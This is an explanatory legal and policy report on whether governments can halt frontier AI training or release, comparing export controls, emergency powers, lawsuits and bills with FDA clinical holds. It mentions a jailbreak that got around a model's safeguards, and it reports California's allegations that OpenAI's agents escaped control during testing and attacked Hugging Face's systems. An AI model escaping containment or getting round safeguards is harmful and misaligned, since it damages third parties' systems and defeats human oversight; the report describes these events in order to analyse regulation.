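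China's assessment requirement does not cover training. Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (LexisNexis translation) exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without an assessment under these rules. The Measures require training data to come from lawful sources, but only for providers of public services. An earlier draft would also have required providers to retrain models within three months to prevent illegal content from recurring, but the government dropped that requirement from the final version.

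The assessment is also of limited use as a model for an AI pause because it is built around public opinion and illegal content. It may catch a chatbot that produces banned political material but miss one that is dangerous in a laboratory or on a company's own network.

The United Kingdom has no comparable statute for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' cooperation and cannot forbid their training or release.

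### Enacted regimes beside the IND

The table covers only powers in the named regimes, so it leaves out general laws such as the one behind California's lawsuit.

| Regime | Must anyone be told before training? | Must anyone approve? | Who can order a stop? | What can the stop reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IND for drugs | No notice of laboratory work, but a full application before the first trial in people | Yes, though the FDA's silence for 30 days counts as approval | The FDA, without going to court | Trials in people |
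| US federal AI statutes | No | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | Nobody. The attorney general can seek fines | Nothing. Reports cover release and internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company files a statement about itself, not about each run | No | Nobody. The state can seek fines | Nothing. Reports cover release and internal use |
| Illinois, in stages from January 2027 | The company files a statement about itself | No | Nobody. The attorney general can seek fines | Nothing. Auditors check compliance each year from 2028 |
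| EU AI Act | Sometimes, if the developer already knows that the model will pass the threshold | No | The Commission, by a request backed by fines | Models on the EU market, probably not the training of new ones |
| China, 2023 Interim Measures | No | Some public services need a security assessment and a filing | The authorities, by suspending a service | Services to the public, not training or internal use |

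## How did the United States restrict frontier models in 2026 without a licensing law?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline by using export controls, which normally govern what American companies may send abroad. That month, government officials only asked OpenAI to delay the public release of one of its models, and the company agreed. No statute required either company to get permission before releasing a model.

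### The order of 2 June

In May, President Trump cancelled an event to sign an earlier version of Executive Order 14409, telling reporters that he did not want to hinder America's lead over China, according to Newsday. He signed the final version on 2 June. The earlier draft included a request for 90 days' access to advanced models before publication. The final version shortened this to a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, dropped his opposition after that change, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

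The order is mainly about cybersecurity. A model that finds flaws in software can help an electricity company repair them or help a criminal exploit them. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decide how much cyber capability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and they can help officials choose those partners.

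AI developers can decline to take part in the order's review, whereas drug sponsors cannot opt out of the FDA's 30-day review. The order also does not specify what happens if officials still object to a model on the thirtieth day. According to the Brennan Center, the developer could apparently release it anyway but might face legal and financial consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps: major developers might stay out, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find dangers.

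Section 3(c) provides that "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing AI models. The order therefore gives officials no new power to block a model. But section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give federal agencies, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### How an order about foreigners removed a model for everyone

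On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

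The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that "until further notice" the company must apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere (NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties if it did not.

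The directive applied inside the United States because American export law covers "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in San Francisco who was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident therefore counted as foreign, even if they worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

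Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans too, and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. An official had told Axios that the model must stay "locked down" until the government strengthened its own defences. That supports the argument, but an official worried only about foreign hackers could have said the same.

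### The authority Commerce cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a particular company that it needs a licence because a product might be diverted to military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. The bureau does so in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

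It was unclear whether letting someone use a model is an export. A user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on computers the company controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think the law already covered it.

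Commerce could reply that access to a model can amount to access to its technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own system on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument and finds it weak. Engineers can also, with difficulty, recover source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

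Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal basis more plausible. The weights are clearly technology, so Commerce could restrict foreign employees who had access to them. The government might also argue that a model's answers are controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a cyber weapon. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers. The letter also covered foreigners of every nationality, while the rule on military intelligence concerns a specific group of countries.

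Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). The company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, which made the request largely moot.

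### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter arrived. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted them, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

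He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing the bureau's assessment of the risks the models "now presented" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says that the classifier stops over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, staff to help officials test them and computing power for research. Some of these promises extended existing work. It is unclear which promises, if any, Lutnick had demanded.

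The two sides never agreed on how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that weaker ones could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with another model.

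### The directive beside a clinical hold

| | Directive of 12 June | Clinical hold |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ground | Foreign military intelligence users might obtain the models | A ground set out in the statute or regulations, such as unreasonable risk to patients or missing information |
| Evidence disclosed | No details in the letter and only spoken evidence by that evening, according to Anthropic | A brief basis with the order, then a written explanation within 30 days |
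| Notice | About 90 minutes to comply. Officials say they had first asked Anthropic to act | Discussion beforehand, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk |
| Route to resumption | A licence application or negotiation, with no published test for lifting the order | A response to each listed problem, which the FDA must answer within 30 days |
| Review | No review by other departments before the order. A customer challenged it in court | More senior FDA officials, then a federal court |
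| Equal treatment | One company's models | Separate orders, which the FDA can issue to every sponsor with the same problem |

The directive was not unusually abrupt by the standards of drug regulation. Anthropic's models were back after 18 days, when a company under an FDA hold might still have been waiting for a written explanation. Lutnick's letter was also meant to be private, as FDA hold letters normally are. The public learned of it because Anthropic announced it, and Bloomberg later published the text.

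A drug company can learn from the FDA's letter what it must do to resume, whereas Anthropic had to work out the government's concern from conversations. The fix also did not closely match the reason given in Lutnick's letter. He wrote about who might obtain the models, but the new classifier limits what Fable 5 will do for anyone, including Americans. If the only problem had been that foreign spies might get the models, Anthropic might have solved it by checking users' identities.

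Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had formally reviewed the directive and that the law did not require such a review. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary export licence applications. Kessler denied that the bureau had acted because of a phone call from Amazon and said it had assessed the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of Commerce, according to S&P Global (2026). That body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests AI models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

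Anthropic's best argument was about equal treatment. The company said that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything new. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Commerce named two products from one company, whereas the FDA's 2003 holds applied to every sponsor using the suspect technique.

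Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had designated it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. This does not show that Lutnick acted out of spite, and the government sought limits on a competitor's model two weeks later. But there was no published standard that Anthropic could show it had met or that the government could show it was applying fairly.

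### OpenAI's limited release

The White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June OpenAI gave a small group of customers access. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that the government had to clear them first. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials would decide case by case, and that it was unclear what criteria they were using.

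CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026)). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI said that it had received a green light from the government, but a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official also said that the June order bars mandatory preclearance, but the order only declines to authorise it.

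As the official said, OpenAI was formally free to refuse, because it had received no legal order. But officials say Anthropic had turned down a request earlier that month, and within hours it had lost access to customers worldwide. OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might lead to further action.

OpenAI's case is closer than Anthropic's to a hold on a proposed drug trial. Officials examined GPT-5.6 before most customers had it, so the delay did not break products that other companies had already built on the model. Companies that relied on Anthropic's Fable 5 were exposed to that disruption.

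### What the restrictions left alone

Neither measure stopped anyone from training a model. Anthropic's American employees could keep working on new models, and during the restriction the company trained the classifier that helped end it. OpenAI's agreement limited which customers could use GPT-5.6 but did not restrict the company's own use of it.

The directive did interrupt some internal use at Anthropic. Its foreign employees lost access on 12 June and could regain it only after the letter of 26 June. Many AI researchers are foreign, so a long ban like this might slow a developer down considerably. Rozenshtein warned that it could also exclude some of the people needed to fix the safety problem. But the effect on a company would depend on the nationality of its staff, and a developer with only American researchers could carry on with the same dangerous work.

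The directive also did not affect other companies' models, and GPT-5.5 remained on sale throughout. The directive could cut off users' access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic had not published the model's weights.

### Gold Eagle, the August framework and the accord

The government's later measures in 2026 relied on cooperation. On 14 July it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 had called for. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that government agencies and companies use it to find and verify flaws in the software behind critical infrastructure and to coordinate repairs, with help from frontier AI. Companies take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle does not restrict any model, but it could make restrictions less necessary, because a model that can find flaws is less dangerous once software owners have repaired them.

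On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework for testing new models was final, but gave no details (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The classified tests may need to stay secret, since they could show an attacker what to look for. It is less clear why the procedure should be secret, given that the FDA's grounds for stopping a drug trial are public.

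Trump signed another executive order on 29 September, making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Webindia123, 2026, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*).

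The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The companies have not agreed when the auditors must finish their work. Because the pledges are voluntary, the accord would not require a company to stop anything after a bad audit.

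### Is this licensing without a law?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone, because they let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Congress never voted for this. The think tank warns that a president could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party's. He could also delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect them under an unpublished framework.

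The think tank accepts that the government may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts.

Administration officials have defended cooperation as better than regulation. The vice president did so when the accord was announced (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The argument has some force, because AI companies were releasing models with new cyber abilities within weeks of one another, and Congress rarely legislates that fast. In the GPT-5.6 case, officials examined a model and discussed changes with its developer in less than a month, without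 a court case.

But Kessler also showed that the system was not entirely voluntary. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model, and that any company considering ignoring the June order's process now knew this. A company that cooperates after hearing that is responding at least partly to a threat.

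The developers accepted the restrictions without endorsing them. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called its limited release a "short-term step" and said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept useful tools from customers, including people defending computer networks. Anthropic was more willing to accept government control in principle. On the night it switched off its models, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts. After the restrictions ended, it asked for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

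The pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic can fairly be called "de facto licensing", but it lacked parts of a full licensing system. Someone who applies for a licence can usually find out the criteria and get a decision. The two companies had no published criteria to meet, and Lutnick reserved the right to change his mind about the access he had allowed. Nor was any developer obliged to tell the government about a new model, as it would be under a licensing authority. Officials had tested Fable 5 before its release, but they learned of the jailbreak from Amazon's researchers after the public was using the model.

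## Could emergency, trade or consumer-protection powers stop a training run?

No federal power clearly lets an official order an American company to stop training a model on its own computers. The Defense Production Act comes closest, but no president has used it that way and a court might well reject the attempt. Export rules limit the computing power available to Chinese developers but not to American ones. California has asked a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests and trains its models, but that order would bind only OpenAI.

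The reach of these older laws matters because federal AI policy depends on them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409 continues an approach based on voluntary testing, partnerships with companies and agencies' existing powers. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys the possible powers, including the laws on nuclear and biological weapons, and concludes that existing law could not support a full system for licensing the making and spread of frontier models. A power too weak for licensing might still be enough to stop a single training run, which is a smaller task.

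### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to let the president direct industry for the national defence. It has since widened the act's definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the definition might cover a model that could attack an electricity grid. The act lapses unless Congress renews it. The latest extension ran through September 2026 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*), so an order issued now would depend on a further renewal.

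The government most often uses the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first. The president can require that work on a defence contract "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order". This does not forbid a company to train a model. The government could try to displace a training run by ordering a huge amount of computing, but it would have to pay for the work. The regulations also normally let a company refuse an order for a service it does not perform, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer that sells access to its models but does not rent out its training computers could argue that this exception applies.

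The allocation power goes further, letting the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities in such manner, upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for the national defence. During the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to apply Title I of the act, which contains these powers, to AI. The government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet its licensing conditions, or it could order developers that don't meet those conditions to give priority to other work. The second method could in theory stop a company from training on computers it already owns. The act's definition of "services" also includes developing a critical technology item, so the government could argue that training is itself a service it can allocate.

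Critics of President Biden's use of the act objected that it is about production, not restriction. Rationing weakens that objection, since a civilian factory that cannot get copper has to stop work. A bigger problem is that courts have rarely had to decide how far the power extends. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge, who found that presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the act mainly to get more masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies. A judge may doubt that Congress meant the same words to cover a ban on making a new technology. Bullock and colleagues thought such an aggressive use of Title I was unlikely.

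The government's most serious threat to use Title I against an AI company was meant to obtain a model, not to halt training. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke the act to get its model on the Pentagon's terms, including for uses the company had ruled out. Had he done so, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest, because defying an order is a crime, and gone to court within days to have the order suspended. Baker notes that even a doubtful power can get results in a negotiation simply because it is available. A developer threatened with a halt might likewise postpone a training run to avoid a legal fight, even if it expected to win.

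The act is more reliable for gathering information. Section 705 lets the president obtain it "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", without declaring an emergency. Biden's reporting rule for large training runs appears to have rested on this section. The Commerce Department has mostly used it for one-off surveys of particular industries, and as of 2024 it had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Section 705 does not let officials refuse a training run, so a new reporting rule based on it would have the same limit as Biden's.

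Section 708 could help developers stop voluntarily. Competitors that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many agreements to limit output. Section 708 gives companies a defence against antitrust suits if the president approves their voluntary agreement for the national defence. Bullock and colleagues suggest such an agreement could include a pause or an agreed pace for increasing the size of training runs. Any company could decline to join.

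### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that presidents use for sanctions, lets the president "prevent or prohibit" the use of property or dealings in it after declaring a national emergency. But the act covers only "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", and the threat must come mainly from outside the United States. It would not cover an American company training a model on its own chips in Texas, even if officials feared the company would lose control of the model, because both the property and the danger would be domestic.

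The government could point to the words "any interest" and argue that foreign investors have an interest in the developer's computers, and that the foreign threat is that spies will steal the weights. But its power would then depend on who had financed the company. It could not stop an equally dangerous run by a developer funded only by Americans.

On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had relied on the act's power to "regulate" importation. The majority answered that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that IEEPA's long list of powers does not mention tariffs or duties. Three of the six justices in the majority also said that emergency laws are not exempt from the rule that a president needs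 clear authority for extraordinary powers.

The ruling left the power to prohibit intact. The dissent, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, noted that nobody disputed the president's power to embargo all imports from a country in an emergency. A president could perhaps use that power to block imports of AI chips. This would slow American developers' expansion, since the most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan, but developers could keep training with the chips they already had.

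An order can also have a large effect before a court finds it unlawful. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but put their decisions on hold, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A legally doubtful order against an AI developer might delay a training run for months, although a court could suspend the order at once.

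Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, another emergency law, might apply to computers inside the country. It authorises the president to seize or shut down electronic "devices" in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues say these might include computers and servers, in which case the president might be able to switch off a data centre, whoever owned it. They consider this use unlikely. A court would have to accept that Congress had provided for AI chips in a law about telephones, telegraphs and radio.

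### Presidential power without a statute

A president might claim that the Constitution allows him to stop a dangerous training run. The main obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and the Court found it in neither. Some laws, including the Defense Production Act, did allow the government to take property, but it admitted that it had not met their conditions.

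Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. When Congress has been silent, the president's power is uncertain and may depend on events. Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden a federal halt to AI training, so a president's power to order one would probably be uncertain. Truman lost even though the country was at war and the army needed steel. A president acting in peacetime, on a forecast of what an unfinished model might do, would have a weaker case.

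A president's claim would be stronger if a model were already attacking American computer systems, because he could say he was defending the country. That might justify disconnecting the computers involved, but it would not give him a general power to stop similar runs as a precaution, like the one the FDA used to stop similar trials in 2003.

### Chips and remote access

The closest existing control on training is the United States' restriction on exporting advanced training chips to China. Chinese developers got around this by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to prevent this. The bureau attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

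The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a data centre abroad already has the chips and starts using them to serve such companies.

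"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in export law. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several linked buildings.

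The rule also affects computing that Chinese companies already rent. Under guidance from May 2026, quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), "bona fide" data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had. Under the November rule, a data centre already supplying significant computing power to these companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Because the stated penalty is the loss of future chips, an operator could keep a Chinese customer and give up expansion, though most would have reason to choose the chips.

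Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast comes from people who may want the rule relaxed, and even if it is right, Moonshot would keep training models, only more slowly. The rule limits the supply of computing power but does not forbid training, so a company with enough chips from elsewhere can continue.

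American developers escape the rule because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on the size or danger of the training run. The rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying users with American headquarters if the exporter reports the shipment. An American developer could therefore train a model in a Malaysian data centre with chips that a Chinese competitor could not use there. If the developer trains in the United States on chips bought there, there is no export to license.

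The June directive against Anthropic extended export law to people inside the United States, but it cut off access to finished models. The November rule also abolished the government's one general export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025. Meanwhile, the government has tightened its control over chips.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Other agencies can act against a company after something has gone wrong. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh that injury. Because likely injury is enough, the commission does not have to wait for the injury to happen.

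In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The companies must answer, but a subpoena does not require them to stop training.

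To go further, the FTC would have to bring a case or agree a settlement. Its powers are well suited to false promises about safety, because it could compare the promise with the company's conduct. Training is harder to challenge, because a model that nobody outside the company has used has no customers to injure. The commission would have a better argument if a model broke out of its test environment and damaged other people's systems. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. But that case concerned how the company had obtained its data, and the models already existed.

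Bullock and colleagues thought the FTC might use its powers to track AI development but was unlikely to use them for licensing. The subpoenas so far fit that prediction.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Defense Department used the government's power as a customer against Anthropic. When Hegseth threatened the company in February, officials said that without an agreement they could invoke the Defense Production Act or designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Grantham-Philips in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Officials chose the designation.

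One of the laws involved, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the department use "covered procurement actions" to keep a supplier's products out of certain military systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system, according to *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The department cannot use this law to stop the supplier from making those products or selling them to private customers, so Anthropic could go on training models.

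Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's action. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

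A government that wanted to slow AI development could refuse contracts to any developer that trained a model without meeting certain conditions. Bullock and colleagues thought funding conditions of some kind were reasonably likely. But a developer with enough private customers could give up the government's business and keep training.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit reaches training more directly than any federal action so far. In August, the California Department of Justice opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and it served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November.

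In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but omits or removes them during training and experiments. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with his office, according to Boone. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

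Bonta is suing OpenAI under California's laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, which apply to any business. He wants civil penalties, an injunction and "abatement", an order to remove the cause of a nuisance. He says the nuisance arises from unsafe testing and development, so a judge who agreed could order OpenAI to isolate its experiments better and watch them more closely. The judge might also forbid some experiments until OpenAI had done so, which would partially halt development. Bonta calls for adequate safeguards and oversight, and says AI can bring great benefits if companies develop it safely. He does not argue in his introduction that frontier training should end.

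Even a strict injunction would be narrower than the FDA's 2003 holds, because an injunction generally binds only the defendant and those acting with it. To stop similar work at Anthropic or Google, Bonta would have to sue each company and prove that its own conduct broke the law. The FDA could issue holds to every sponsor on the same day and for the same reason, without first proving in court that any of them had done wrong.

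The FDA can also stop a clinical trial because the drug's sponsor has withheld safety information. If Bonta is right that OpenAI has withheld information, he has to ask a court to enforce his demands, and OpenAI can keep training in the meantime. He could seek a preliminary injunction to stop some of the work before a full trial, but he would still have to persuade a judge that the facts justified it.

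An order against one company makes sense if the problem is that company's management, as the FDA judged it to be at the University of Pennsylvania after Jesse Gelsinger's death. Much of Bonta's complaint is about management, since he accuses OpenAI of ignoring warnings and breaking its own policies. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. If so, the danger lies in the method, as it did in the French gene therapy trial. That would be a reason to change or stop the same work at every laboratory, but the judge in San Francisco cannot order this with only OpenAI in court.

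## Which bills before Congress would let the government halt frontier AI?

Three proposals from late 2026 would let the federal government block dangerous AI models. As of 4 December 2026, none is law. The draft SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July could also limit training. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

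### The SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to a press release on Targeted News Service. It is a discussion draft, which lets the sponsors collect comments before they introduce a bill.

The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials would see a model earlier than they do under California's SB 53.

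The Secretary could also issue emergency halting orders. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes this as a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Her description suggests the orders would apply to particular existing models.

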